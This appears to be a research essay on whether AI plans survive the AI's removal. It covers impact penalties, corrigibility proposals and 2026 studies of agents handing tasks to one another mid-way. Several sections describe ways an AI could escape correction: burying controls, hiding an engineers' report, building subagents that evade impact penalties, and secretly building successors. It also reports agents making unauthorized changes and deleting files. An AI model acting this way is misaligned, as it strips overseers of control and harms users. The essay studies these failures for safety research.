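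In a text adventure game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them. A violation meant choosing an action that was ethically worse than the least harmful option available. Without the penalty, the violation rate was 21.5 percent and the average reward was 54. With a target violation rate of 15 percent, the rate fell to 12.7 percent and the reward was about the same, at 55.5. With a target of 5 percent, the rate fell to 6.2 percent and the reward fell to 39.5. On programming tasks, harm also stayed close to the target, but performance dropped more.

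The guarantee assumes that the baseline action is harmless in every state, because the method falls back on it whenever the penalty is high enough. In the game, the baseline was the option with the fewest violations, which is a better choice than doing nothing. A driver on a bend may have no harmless next step, and an AI running plan A can't stop without spoiling the town's water. Overman and Bayati also say their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

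When models judge side effects, the penalty depends on those models' values. AUP avoided this by using random goals. *HarvestBench* (2026), for example, tests whether models will give up resources to avoid killing animals, and every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals.

AI models still commonly cause side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of runs that achieved the goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for similar cases in which a coding agent finishes a harmless task but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. A user who sees that the task is done may not look for the damage.

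Other researchers have studied whether someone can undo an action. *Learning to Undo* (2025) gave agents in two small environments an estimate of how reversible each action was and a way to roll actions back. Catastrophic failures and illegal actions fell by more than 99 percent, mostly because of the rollback. Using one part of the estimate without rollback did harm. This suggests that knowing which actions are reversible may not help much after the AI is removed unless someone can still reverse them.

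*POLAR* (2026) grades how reversible a language model's tool calls are, and describes systems that prepare compensating actions in advance or keep a record that a separate undo agent can work through. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) argues that an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. Someone also needs a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, and a recovery method shown to succeed without destroying later work. The people who replace an AI may lack all of these even if the AI had them.

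No published experiment seems to have stopped a language-model agent partway through a task, with and without an impact penalty, and scored what happened next.

### Whose options the penalty protects

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent itself could still do. Plan A removes almost none of the AI's options, since the AI could switch to another method of dosing at any time. Even after a rollout in which the AI stops for a day, the published formulas measure how well it could do if it then came back. A plan can therefore have a low impact by these measures and still have a low removal value. POWER also covers only the agent's own options.

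An impact penalty can also discourage a plan with a high removal value. A plan in which the AI spent a year teaching the staff chemistry might have an excellent removal value, but it would greatly change what the town could do, and a penalty that counted all changes in the staff's abilities would discourage it. An AI that never did anything would have no impact, and removing it would leave the town exactly as it was.

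The closest measure of the harm a shutdown would do compares two imagined worlds, one in which the agent stops now and one in which it never started. If the measure uses what the remaining people can achieve and counts only losses, it resembles caution with the never-started world as the neutral level. It requires a good simulator and doesn't reward leaving people better off.

The future-task bonus is closer to a handoff. Before the task ends, $D$ is $1-\gamma$, which amounts to assuming that a new job may begin at any step, with a probability of 1 percent if $\gamma$ is 0.99. The bonus has the same form as the takeover objective, with a successor who has the agent's skills and a random goal. The successor starts work immediately, so the bonus wouldn't show that a car on a bend needs a driver. But designers could replace the agent's skills in the formula with those of the people who would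 actually take over.

Suppose the town might later want any of ten changes to its water supply. After either plan, the AI could make all ten, so the published bonus is the same for both. If the staff could make two of them after plan A and eight after plan B, a bonus based on what the staff can do would be $0.2\beta$ for plan A and $0.8\beta$ for plan B. Plan A scores 10 points more while the AI stays, so the AI chooses plan B once $\beta$ is above about 17. The designers need an estimate of what the staff can do without the AI, but they don't have to know which change the town will want.

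## Plans that outlast the AI but also resist correction

A plan can survive the AI's removal because nobody can stop it. This is the main objection to training agents on how well things go without them. An agent rewarded for success after its removal may take irreversible steps, leave machines running that don't respond to people, or hand control to a successor that shares its goal. In Levinstein and Rushing's example, the microbes that fill the galaxy and calculate π would keep going without the AI that released them. Whether training favors such plans depends mostly on whose judgment is used to score them.

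### A reservoir that nobody can drain

In an invented example, a town asks an AI to keep its reservoir full. Under a sealed plan, the AI installs automatic pumps and buries the controls in concrete. Under an open plan, it installs the same pumps and adds a lever that lets the staff lower the water. The pumps don't need the AI, so both plans keep working after it is removed. There is a 30 percent chance that the town will later want the water lower, perhaps because engineers find a crack in the dam.

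The AI's goal gives 100 points for a reservoir that stays full and 0 for one that people lower. The residents get 100 if they never change their minds. If they do, they get 90 if they can lower the water and 0 if they can't.

| Score after the AI leaves | Sealed plan | Open plan |
|---|---|---|
| By the AI's goal | 100 | 70 |
| By what the residents wanted on the first day | 100 | 70 |
| By what the residents want at the time | 70 | 97 |

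The sealed plan beats the open plan on the first two scores and loses to it on the third. Under either of the first two scores, removing the AI more often in training doesn't help. An AI that stayed in control could guard the lever and get 100 from the open plan as well, so a higher chance of removal only makes the sealed plan more attractive.

The middle row is a problem for designers, who usually write the score before training starts. They may have asked the residents what they wanted and recorded the answer accurately, but the sealed plan still scores higher. A good score has to allow for people learning something new, even if the chance of that is small. If keeping the lever in working order lowers the open plan's score by 2 points, that plan still serves the residents' later wishes better whenever the chance that they change their minds is above about 2 percent.

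Scoring by later wishes also has a loophole. The AI gains 3 points if nobody changes their mind, so it has a small incentive to hide the engineers' report. The people who judge the outcome therefore need accurate information, which Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition is meant to ensure.

### Entrenchment

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson call it entrenchment when an AI pursues a harmless goal to extremes. Suppose an AI gets utility only if it makes at least a thousand paperclips. It makes a million and is 99.999 percent sure that it has succeeded. If it maximizes expected utility and assigns every possible event a nonzero probability, it can still raise its expected utility by making more paperclips and checking them again. It therefore keeps using resources until it is competing with people for them.

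For the reservoir AI, the 30 percent chance that the town lowers the water is a much bigger threat than a miscount. If the AI expects to be removed, it has to deal with that threat beforehand, whereas it could wait if it expected to stay. Training it to plan for removal could therefore lead it to entrench its plan sooner.

An AI can make its work hard to correct without trying to. Hudson points out that an AI may prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect, and it could block corrections to its work in the same way. For example, it might cover the controls in concrete just because that is the cheapest way to keep frost off them.

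A designer might try the opposite rule and require the AI's influence to end when the AI does. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Stuart Armstrong explains that this would backfire because the AI would have a reason to build powerful subagents that carefully reverse its influence if anyone destroyed it. If a town switched off such an AI, the subagents might empty the town's reservoir.

### Helpers that escape the penalty

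Armstrong described the general problem in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015). Once an AI has built other agents to do its task, turning off the original achieves little. Many other restrictions fail in the same way. An AI limited to a certain number of computer cycles can use some of them to build an agent without that limit. Even an AI that wants to shut itself down has no reason to want its subagents shut down too.

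Designers can't simply ban subagents, because nobody has a good definition of one. Armstrong asks whether the term would cover a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that run on different computers and occasionally communicate. An AI that benefits from having subagents will look for something useful that falls just outside whatever definition the designers choose.

Impact measures seem to avoid the need for a definition, since they limit an AI's effects instead of listing what it may build. One such measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes changes in what the agent could achieve at other goals. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows how an agent can get around AUP.

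In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. It also receives a penalty that depends on how quickly it could reach a red button, compared with how quickly it could have done so had it never acted. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot takes a longer route to avoid the penalty.

But it can also build a second robot and send that one down the short route. The first robot stays where it is, so its distance from the red button doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. This works only if the first robot can't redirect the second. If the second robot would obey a shout of "go south", the first could get the red button pressed almost at once, and the penalty would apply.

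A penalty meant to stop an AI from gaining power gives the AI a reason to build a helper that it cannot control and whose program is hard to change. People who later wanted to stop the helper would get no help from the original AI. If the penalty also counts losses of ability, the AI needs a helper that obeys some of its orders. Armstrong expects that a capable AI could design a helper that satisfies both conditions well enough.

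The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, is even easier to get around. The robot programs its helper to wait for two turns and then act without restriction. Building the helper doesn't change how fast the robot could reach the red button, because the helper is still waiting when the comparison ends. From then on the robot does nothing, so it incurs no penalty under this baseline whatever the helper does, and the helper in effect becomes its successor.

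An agent can use the same trick without a helper. If the robot first disables its own ability to turn, it can take the short route without ever being able to reach the red button. Armstrong's general lesson is that an agent can restrict its own future choices to avoid a penalty on what it could do.

A penalty for reducing what the town's staff can do would be harder to avoid this way, because it would apply to any helper that hindered the staff, no matter who controlled the helper. The AI could still build a helper that blocked the staff from every job except those the penalty covers. The designers would therefore need the penalty to cover a broad range of jobs, preferably one the AI couldn't predict.

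### Successors that are harmless but hard to stop

Daniel Filan and Alex Turner touched on this problem in their 2018 discussion of AUP. Turner suggested that an AI working as a chauffeur could build a self-driving car that needed only one action to start. Filan inferred that an AUP agent might generally work by creating a successor to carry out a low-impact plan and then doing nothing itself. The successor would be harder to interrupt than the original, which Filan called somewhat unfortunate.

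Another reader asked about copies without an off switch. Turner replied that the penalty would count a successor's whole expected impact when the agent switched the successor on, so the agent couldn't avoid the penalty by delegating. But Turner conceded that the part of the penalty that discourages an agent from avoiding shutdown would not carry over to the successor. Armstrong's examples cast doubt on Turner's claim about delegation. Even if that claim holds, the penalty would allow a successor that can't be stopped, like a car that drives gently to the right address even after its passengers decide to go somewhere else.

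A similar question came up about Thornley's proposal for agents with no preference about how long they run. Thornley expects such an agent not to spend resources hiding its subagents, and also points out that exact copies are easy to make and would have the same harmless preferences. To build a capable agent with different preferences, the AI would probably have to train one, and would then face its own problem of getting that agent to do what it wanted.

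A reader found a counterexample to an earlier version, which relied on a rule called timestep dominance. Under this rule, the AI must reject an option if another does at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for some. Suppose the AI wants paperclips and can build a successor that will keep making them after the AI shuts down. The table shows the number of paperclips in thousands, using invented figures.

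| | AI shut down before the successor is ready | AI shut down afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the successor openly | 2 | 40 |
| Builds the successor secretly | 1 | 85 |

Secrecy makes the plan slightly worse in the first column. In the second column the secret plan does far better, because people who know about the successor will fight it even if they have left the original AI running. Each plan does better in one column, so the rule allows the AI to hide what it is doing. An agent that gave the two columns equal weight would choose secrecy, with an average of 43 against 21.

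Thornley called this a nice point, but replied that if the AI builds a successor openly and nobody shuts it down, that suggests people are more cooperative than the AI had thought, which would raise the 40. The critic doubted that anyone could say why people would leave an AI running in such an unlikely situation. Both treated the case as unresolved, and the critic offered it only as a worst case. The case still shows that an agent can be fully willing to shut down while its plan depends on people not finding out about its successor.

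### Requiring a plan to be durable and abortable

One reply is to require that plans be abortable as well as durable, so that they continue when the AI is gone but stop when people tell them to. The reservoir plan meets both requirements, because the pumps keep running if the AI's computers lose power and a member of staff can stop them by pulling the lever.

The lever has to work without the AI, so the plan can't rely on even the little further work that Yudkowsky's abort button allowed.

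Each subagent also needs its own way to be stopped, a requirement that Nayebi calls "corrigible progeny". Hudson's method for enforcing it lets the AI refuse changes on behalf of every agent it builds, so the AI loses nothing by building agents that accept them. The method also has designers impose a penalty for building any agent that would resist changes, with the penalty set larger than anything the AI could gain.

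Instead of listing every action that creates such agents, Hudson suggests asking, as a rough test for the near future, whether an action trains a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible. That might catch an AI training its own replacement, but it would miss an AI whose plan is hard to reverse for physical reasons, such as one that involves pouring concrete.

Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary agent altered by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, the result that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually finish. But Nayebi shows that checking over a fixed number of steps can be practical.

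This suggests giving anything the AI leaves behind an expiry date, though this goes beyond Nayebi's result. If the reservoir's pumps could run for only 90 days unless the staff renewed them, a check would have to cover only 90 days. The plan would be less durable because the staff might forget to renew the pumps, so the designers would have to make sure the dam was safe with them off, much as an automated car's emergency maneuver has to end somewhere safe.

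*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* builds a similar pair of requirements into the AI. An AI that pursued its ordinary goal until someone pressed the shutdown button might create child agents that resisted shutdown, or commit itself in ways that made it harder to switch goals afterwards. The proposed AI therefore contains two agents, one for the goal before a press and one for the goal after it, and both must agree to every action. The second agent has good reason to veto actions that would make its goal harder to achieve later.

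### Empowering the people in charge

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would make people's ability to correct the AI its only goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI models whose overriding objective is to empower their principals, the particular people who are supposed to guide and control them. Harms worries that if an AI had other goals, the incentives they create could override its corrigibility.

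Harms defines a corrigible agent as one that robustly acts to let its principal freely fix flaws in its structure, thoughts and actions, including the consequences of those actions. The principal can fix a consequence if they can bring the world closer to how it would have been if the agent had acted differently. The sealed reservoir fails this test even after the AI is gone, because the controls are still under the concrete.

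The word "robustly" means that the agent should behave well even when damaged or flawed. Harms compares such an agent to a factory that makes spacecraft parts. If something goes wrong, a robust factory either keeps making good parts, perhaps more slowly, or stops and reports the problem, rather than delivering defective parts. Removal is an extreme kind of damage, so by extension people should still be able to make corrections when the AI can no longer help them. The word "freely" rules out secretly controlling the principal, so it would also rule out the loophole of hiding the engineers' report.

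Harms also tried to turn the idea into mathematics. In a simplified form, the agent maximizes

$$\text{power}=\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\left[v\big(f(v',v)\big)-v\big(f(v',v')\big)\right]$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are two sets of values drawn independently at random, and $f$ is the outcome the AI brings about. The first input to $f$ is what the person really values, and the second is what their actions suggest they want. The first term is how good the outcome is by $v$ when the person acts on $v$, and the second is how good it is by $v$ when the person acts on $v'$. The difference is meant to capture how much acting on one's values helps to realize them.

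In 2025 Harms reported a serious mistake in the formula. In an invented example, people want their house painted either red or blue, with equal chance. The right color is worth 1, the wrong color 0, and a burnt-down house −10. The formula gives 0.5 to an AI that always paints the requested color. It gives 5.5 to an AI that burns the house down whenever the request matches what the person really wants, and otherwise paints the requested color.

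The second AI scores so well because the formula subtracts the term in which actions always match real values, so disasters there raise the score. In practice, people usually do ask for what they want, so this AI would burn down nearly every house.

Harms considered dropping the second term. But an AI with the remaining formula might gather power whenever its instructions were ambiguous and keep it until someone clarified them. Harms kept the mathematics only as a warning and still supports the proposal as stated in words. None of the other researchers who read the proposal seem to have noticed the problem.

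I think the definition in words best explains what is wrong with the sealed plan, because it covers what an AI leaves behind as well as how it behaves. But designers can't calculate anything from it. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms noted that there had been essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea.

### The cake and the restaurant

Another reply is to try to get the same behavior from how ordinary plans fit together. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2025 that goals pursued for the sake of something else come with unspoken limits, which make them safer than final goals.

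Suppose a baker's only goal in life is to bake one chocolate cake. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if the baker runs out of cocoa powder partway through and goes to the shop, it would matter if the oven melted or the eggs got broken on the way out, because the cake still needs them. Getting cocoa is a subgoal, and the baker pursues it in a way that leaves the rest of the plan intact.

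The limits go further in a restaurant. A chef who cares only about the restaurant's long-term success bakes a cake because a customer ordered one. The chef doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or break tools that any other dish might need. Because other chefs are working in the same kitchen, the chef also puts the leftover eggs back where the others will look for them, or tells them where the eggs are.

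Nearly every dish needs clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about one cake might take as much of each as possible, but one who is baking it for the restaurant's sake leaves them available and may even wipe down the counter for someone else.

Wentworth and Lorell then suggest removing the final goal. An AI with only subgoals would avoid interfering with whatever most other plans need, and would make its actions predictable and easy to inspect. If such a chef went home mid-shift, the others could carry on, and they could also change the menu. Similarly, an AI like this managing the reservoir would not bury the controls, since almost any other plan for the water would need them.

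One objection is that the cooks all want the restaurant to succeed. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their chef might ruin the day of a taxi driver in another city. They hope that an AI that left a few key resources alone would rarely obstruct anyone, because so many goals depend on those same resources. One reader predicted that an AI with only subgoals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, because these are useful for nearly everything. The reply was that the AI would do this only where it didn't interfere with other plans, and that everyone else could then use the batteries.

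Another reader pointed out that a chef's good habits do little to keep the kitchen livable for cockroaches. The limits protect only those whose plans the agent takes into account. Readers also raised police work and war, where one side succeeds by blocking the other's plans. Even when the chefs are cooperating, the head chef may have to close the kitchen for renovation and leave the others with nothing to cook. The water plant's changeover week is similar, since making a plan easier to take over can temporarily get in people's way.

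I think the most serious difficulty arises when an AI no longer needs anyone. The chef puts the eggs back because the other chefs' work helps the restaurant. One reader argued that this reasoning fails once an agent has a decisive advantage, because nobody else's goals can then limit what it does. Wentworth and Lorell suggest training an AI on shared tasks alongside many copies of itself or other systems. This could teach it to cooperate as the chefs do, but the trainees would still share a goal, so the training wouldn't show how the AI treats people with different goals.

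### An AI that wants to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson take the opposite approach to entrenchment and propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People put barriers between the AI and its shutdown button, and remove them once it has done useful work. For example, they might keep the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, so the goal also works as a tripwire.

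Goldstein and Robinson argue that an AI whose goal is to be shut down is unlikely to entrench itself. Once it has shut down, it can't do anything more, whereas an AI that has made its paperclips can keep acting to make sure it succeeded. It might want to disempower people beforehand, in case its first attempt to shut down failed. But people might then stop it from reaching the shutdown button, so simply trying to shut down would usually be more reliable. They are more worried about an AI that wants only a temporary shutdown, because it might set up defenses to protect itself while it was off.

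Subagents are also a difficulty, because an AI that expects to be shut down after making enough paperclips might build other AIs to speed up production. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make these safe, probably by giving them shutdown goals as well, since it would face the same risks as a human designer. One reader replied that any AIs accidentally built without the shutdown goal would tend to outlast the others, so even a few could matter. Others feared that an AI eager to be switched off would do harm until somebody switched it off.

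The goal also gives the AI no reason to leave things in good order. If we score a plan only by whether the AI gets shut down, one that ruins the town's water does as well as one that trains the staff. Conitzer tries to limit the damage by making shutdown easy for the AI to achieve. The AI works inside two nested sandboxes, which restrict what a program can access. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. Any dangerous ability should be enough to get the AI out of the inner one, and there is a simple shutdown button just outside it.

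Conitzer worries that an AI that tries to get out and shut itself down might fail for so long, while helping people with many things, that they come to depend on it completely. If it finally succeeded while running the water plant under plan A, which only the AI can operate, the town's service would fall from 100 to 20 without anyone having decided to remove the AI.

People might be able to go back to an older, less capable AI if the damage wasn't too immediate. That wouldn't help if a change in the world, such as a widely publicized discovery, had made the escape possible, because the older AI might then be able to shut itself down too. Conitzer recommends escape puzzles that an AI either solves right away or never solves, so that any AI that leaves does so before anyone relies on it.

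Conitzer also fears that people would respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and switching the AI back on, which would defeat the purpose of the safeguard. A town with no other source of clean water would be under the most pressure to do so.

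## Swapping one software agent for another mid-task

Software agents are easy to remove on purpose because a program can stop a language model partway through a job, save the files as they are, and start another model from the same point, as often as a researcher likes. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly because companies already switch between cheap and expensive models during long jobs. Their results are the closest so far to measured removal values. But nearly all of the agents had only ordinary training, so the results show how resumable their work happens to be, not whether an agent can learn to leave its work resumable.

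### Taking over a half-fixed bug

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that check the repair. The first agent ran on the model Qwen3.6-27B. They stopped it when it first edited the source code, when it first saw a test result after an edit, and when it first edited the code again after a failed test. Only 31 of the 75 runs reached the third point, for a total of 181 interruption points.

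At every point, Gemma 4 31B, Devstral Small 2 and a fresh copy of Qwen each took over four times, always with the original task and the half-changed files. The first time, the successor got nothing else. The other three times, it also got a different record of the earlier work each time, which was the full trace (a log of everything the first agent did and saw), a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields for things like changed files, test results and remaining doubts. The table gives the share of tasks solved and, in brackets, the median number of events, where an event is an action by the successor or a result from a tool.

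| Successor | Files only | Full trace | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% (99) | 52.5% (41) | 51.4% (53) | 50.8% (55) |
| Gemma | 42.5% (49) | 49.2% (21) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (39) |
| Devstral | 34.3% (175) | 49.2% (73) | 43.6% (123) | 44.8% (125) |

Extra information cut the median number of events by 20 to 59 percent. Successors that had only the files spent much of their time working out what the first agent had changed, and often reran the same tests. Extra information had a smaller effect on the number of tasks solved. The full trace produced a statistically significant gain for all three successors, while the two kinds of notes produced one only for Devstral.

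These solved rates mix two different jobs. At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had already fixed the bug, and the successor only had to leave the repair alone. At 110, the bug was still there, and at the remaining 10, the first agent had broken something that used to work. With only the files, successors finished between 13.6 and 23.6 percent of the unfinished repairs. The most helpful kind of information raised this to between 23.6 and 28.2 percent, depending on the successor. Gemma did slightly worse with notes than without them.

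Converted to counts, the percentages show that Devstral solved 79 tasks with its summaries and 62 without. Of the 17 extra tasks, the first agent had already fixed the bug in 13, left the repair unfinished in 3, and broken something in 1. So the summaries mainly kept Devstral from spoiling finished work.

No kind of handoff was best in every case. On one bug only the successor with the full trace succeeded, and on another only the one with the structured note did. Some notes left out the exact test command that mattered for the next edit, and some successors trusted the first agent's mistaken reading of the problem. KC and Budathoki compared these handoffs with each other, not with letting the first agent finish, so their figures give removal values but no dependence gap.

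### Stronger and weaker successors

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) compared handoffs with runs in which one model did the whole job. It used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first model in each pair is cheaper and weaker than the second. The researchers switched models in both directions, at seven points in the first half of a typical run, with four kinds of information. Including the single-model runs, there were 58,000 runs in total.

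Their main measure, quality recovery, places each handoff on a scale from the weaker model working alone (0) to the stronger one working alone (100). If $R$ is the percentage of tasks solved,

$$\text{quality recovery}=100\times\frac{R_{\text{handoff}}-R_{\text{weak}}}{R_{\text{strong}}-R_{\text{weak}}}$$

Take the case where the weaker GPT model starts and the stronger one takes over with only the files. Alone, the two models solved 58.7 and 83.7 percent of the tasks, and the handoff solved 79.7 percent. The handoff therefore gained 21 of a possible 25 points, a recovery of 84 percent. The table gives the recovery for every combination. (Each figure averages seven switch points, so recalculating one from average solved rates can be off by a point or so.)

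| What the successor gets besides the files | Weak to strong, Claude | Weak to strong, GPT | Strong to weak, Claude | Strong to weak, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 47 | 36 | 50 | 79 |
| Summary by the first model | 60 | 40 | 56 | 72 |
| Summary by the successor | 49 | 40 | 42 | 75 |
| Nothing | 64 | 84 | 28 | 53 |

Having no trace produced the best results for a strong successor and the worst for a weak one. The difference between the full trace and no trace is statistically significant in all four columns.

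The likely reason is that a trace contains the first model's theories as well as the facts it found. A weak model's trace contains many mistakes, and a stronger model that reads them tends to build on them. With only the files, the stronger model has to analyze the problem afresh, which it does well. Telling Claude that a different model had produced the trace raised the solved rate only from 69.3 to 70.5 percent, so mistaking the trace for its own work probably explains little of the effect. When a weaker model takes over from a stronger one, the trace gives it an analysis that it might never have reached itself. Without that analysis, the weaker Claude model needed 1.6 times as many steps as it did with the first model's summary, and the weaker GPT model needed twice as many. Ganz and colleagues treat these explanations as descriptive because they didn't test the causes separately.

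The files themselves also lowered Claude's success rate. Ganz and colleagues calculated that Claude, the strong model, would have solved 79.2 percent of tasks if it had discarded everything and started again, compared with 72.4 percent when it inherited the files and 69.2 percent when it inherited the trace too. Starting again would have cost $0.90 a task, including the abandoned work, compared with $1.61 for continuing with the trace. For a much stronger successor, then, the most useful thing the weak agent could leave was a quick way back to the start, which code repositories nearly always have and which is roughly what Yudkowsky's abortable plans provide.

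This seems to conflict with KC and Budathoki's finding that the full trace helped every model. But their models were all of similar size, so a successor was less likely to have better ideas than its predecessor. Devstral, which had solved the fewest tasks from the files alone, gained the most.

The pattern also depends on the task. In conversations where the user reveals the requirements one at a time, a strong Claude successor recovered 86 percent of its advantage even with the full transcript, while a weak successor recovered only 31 percent. Only the successor sees the complete request, so its ability matters most. On hard web-search questions, the strong GPT model recovered 96 percent. An agent that doesn't know which model will replace it, or what that model will be given, can't tailor its handoff to these differences. It could at least keep its findings separate from its theories, so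 that a successor can read one and skip the other.

### Inheriting habits

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found that when one AI replaces another, some of the first AI's behavior can persist through the history it leaves behind. This matters if people removed the first AI because of how it behaved. The 2026 experiments used tasks that span several sessions, such as buying six compatible products on one budget, planning trips for a growing group of travelers, and answering a question through a series of web searches. One model handled about the first quarter, half or three quarters of the sessions, and another did the rest with the first model's complete history, including its reasoning.

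For three pairs of models, they measured how much better or worse the original model scored than its successor when each worked alone, and how much the successor's score changed when it inherited the original model's history instead of having its own. The correlation between the two was 0.93. In the shopping task, for instance, Qwen3.5-27B outscored the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B by nearly 50 points, and the smaller model gained about 35 points when it inherited the larger one's history.

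A simple explanation may be that good models leave good purchases behind, which makes the next purchase easier. To test this, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs of runs whose results, right or wrong, matched in every earlier session. The changes were smaller, but the correlation was still 0.91. The histories could still differ in other ways, such as which wrong product an agent bought.

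The successors' working habits also changed. The small Qwen model normally searched with a few words, but it wrote longer, more detailed queries after inheriting the large model's history. The large model normally mentioned the budget and checked its choices often. After inheriting the small model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the small model.

Replacing the history with summaries weakened these habits in both directions, but it raised scores only when the large model took over. Averaged over the three tasks, the large Qwen model scored 23.7 with the small model's full history and 29.9 with summaries of it, still below its score without any swap. When the small model took over from the large one, summaries cut its score from 28.6 to 14.7. This matches what Ganz and colleagues saw in code. When control passed back and forth several times, Choi and colleagues found that summarizing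 only the weaker model's sessions worked better than passing on the whole history in all 16 combinations they tried.

One exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 53 percent on physics problems with the weaker model's history and 45 percent with its own, apparently because it ran out of space less often before finishing an answer when it had the weaker model's history. The habits in the study were also harmless, but Choi and colleagues cite separate 2026 work by Menon and colleagues in which agents given other models' histories copied those models' departures from the assigned goal. A company that replaced an AI for pursuing the wrong goal would therefore have good reason to check the old AI's history before giving it to its replacement.

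### Notes written from earlier notes

A system that runs for years may go through many replacements. To test what survives a chain of them, Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. One agent played a game for eight lives and remembered everything. In a second version, eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. A note of that length can hold enough information to win, since a fairly weak model won about 96 percent of the time with one written by the designer and less than 1 percent without it.

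All six models learned less in the chain. After eight agents, the chain had progressed about as far as the single agent had after four lives. Liu then changed one thing at a time. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, nothing was lost, so changing the agent did no harm in itself. Most of the damage came from writing summaries of summaries. When the player still got a 300-character note but the note's writer could read the whole record, the chain recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where the loss was largest.

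Telling the writer to record its evidence, revise the inherited note or keep a structured ledger changed little. Some rules only become clear after several lives, and an agent that hasn't understood a rule can't write it down. An agent that prepares for removal by keeping a good running summary may therefore leave its successors less than it seems to. It would do better to store the original record where every later successor can reach it.

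The complete record helped here, whereas a full trace held back the strong successors in the coding study. One difference is that Liu's records contained only screens and actions, without the players' reasoning, and the same model played throughout. But leaving out the reasoning can't fully explain the different results, because when Choi and colleagues removed only the reasoning from a weaker model's history, the large Qwen model's score rose by less than 2 points.

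### Losing a member of a team

In a team of agents, one member can be removed while the others carry on. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) shut down members at random in several published team designs, all running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. The table gives the percentage of tasks the teams completed when writing programs with a graphical interface.

| Design | No shutdowns | Random shutdowns |
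|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.0 | 0 |
| MetaGPT | 70.5 | 7.4 |
| Team with a challenger and an inspector | 68.1 | 4.5 |
| RTADev | 66.3 | 21.9 |
| AgentVerse | 66.5 | 32.9 |
| EvoMAC | 72.8 | 48.0 |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3 | 71.1 |

The six designs other than MA-Mesh performed about equally well while all their agents were present, but very differently once agents began to disappear. A test of finished work alone would miss this difference. Having more agents wasn't enough to keep a design working. MetaGPT gives each agent a fixed role, so the work stops if a role is left unfilled. The design with extra agents for catching errors did even worse than MetaGPT on this task, although it held up better than a team of debaters on science questions.

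Lee and colleagues propose MA-Mesh, a design that attaches a monitor to every agent. If an agent doesn't answer in time, or its work repeatedly fails another agent's check, a manager starts a new agent with the same role. Adding MA-Mesh to MetaGPT raised its result under random shutdowns from 7.4 to 66.9 percent. The improvement comes from replacing agents automatically, and the original agents don't plan any differently. The method also shifts dependence from individual agents to the monitors and the manager, which it assumes never fail.

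### Work that a successor must not repeat

Mistakes are easier to recover from in code than in payments, emails and bookings. A successor working on code can read every file, see what has changed, run the tests and restore an earlier version, and a bad repair harms nobody until someone installs it. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to pay an invoice and send the receipt. If another model takes over after the payment, it has to send the receipt without paying again, so starting afresh, which worked well for the strong Claude model, would be a mistake.

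Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested six successor agents on 1,039 tasks, of which 739 were invented cases with earlier decisions or actions to respect. In one kind of case, the first agent has already changed the address on an order. The score depends on whether the successor both reports the change correctly and avoids repeating it, since a model may do one without the other.

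They compared the end of the earlier transcript with an equally long, organized list of facts, commitments, finished actions and remaining work. Every successor got more results fully correct with the list. The best, GPT-5.4, rose from 44.7 to 52.1 percent. With the full history it reached 57.9 percent, which means it still made at least one mistake in more than four cases out of ten. A different model, GPT-4.1, wrote the lists afterward, so even here the first agent did nothing to prepare.

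Ordinary software can prevent some of these mistakes without help from either agent. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a program replayed shopping, customer-support and travel tasks in 540 runs, letting some finish and interrupting others at different points. New workers then read a saved record to decide what they could continue. If the old process had stopped before its result was final, the record blocked all later steps. In 1,080 checks, no work went ahead without a valid result. Such a record can show whether a payment went through, but not why the agent chose the supplier or what it promised them by phone.

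### Training with a partner that takes over

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, changed the first agent's training and measured the effect on handoffs. They trained two versions of a small language model on competition math. One version wrote its solutions alone. The other wrote each solution jointly with a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and a coin flip after every word decided which of the two wrote the next. Both versions were rewarded for a correct final answer.

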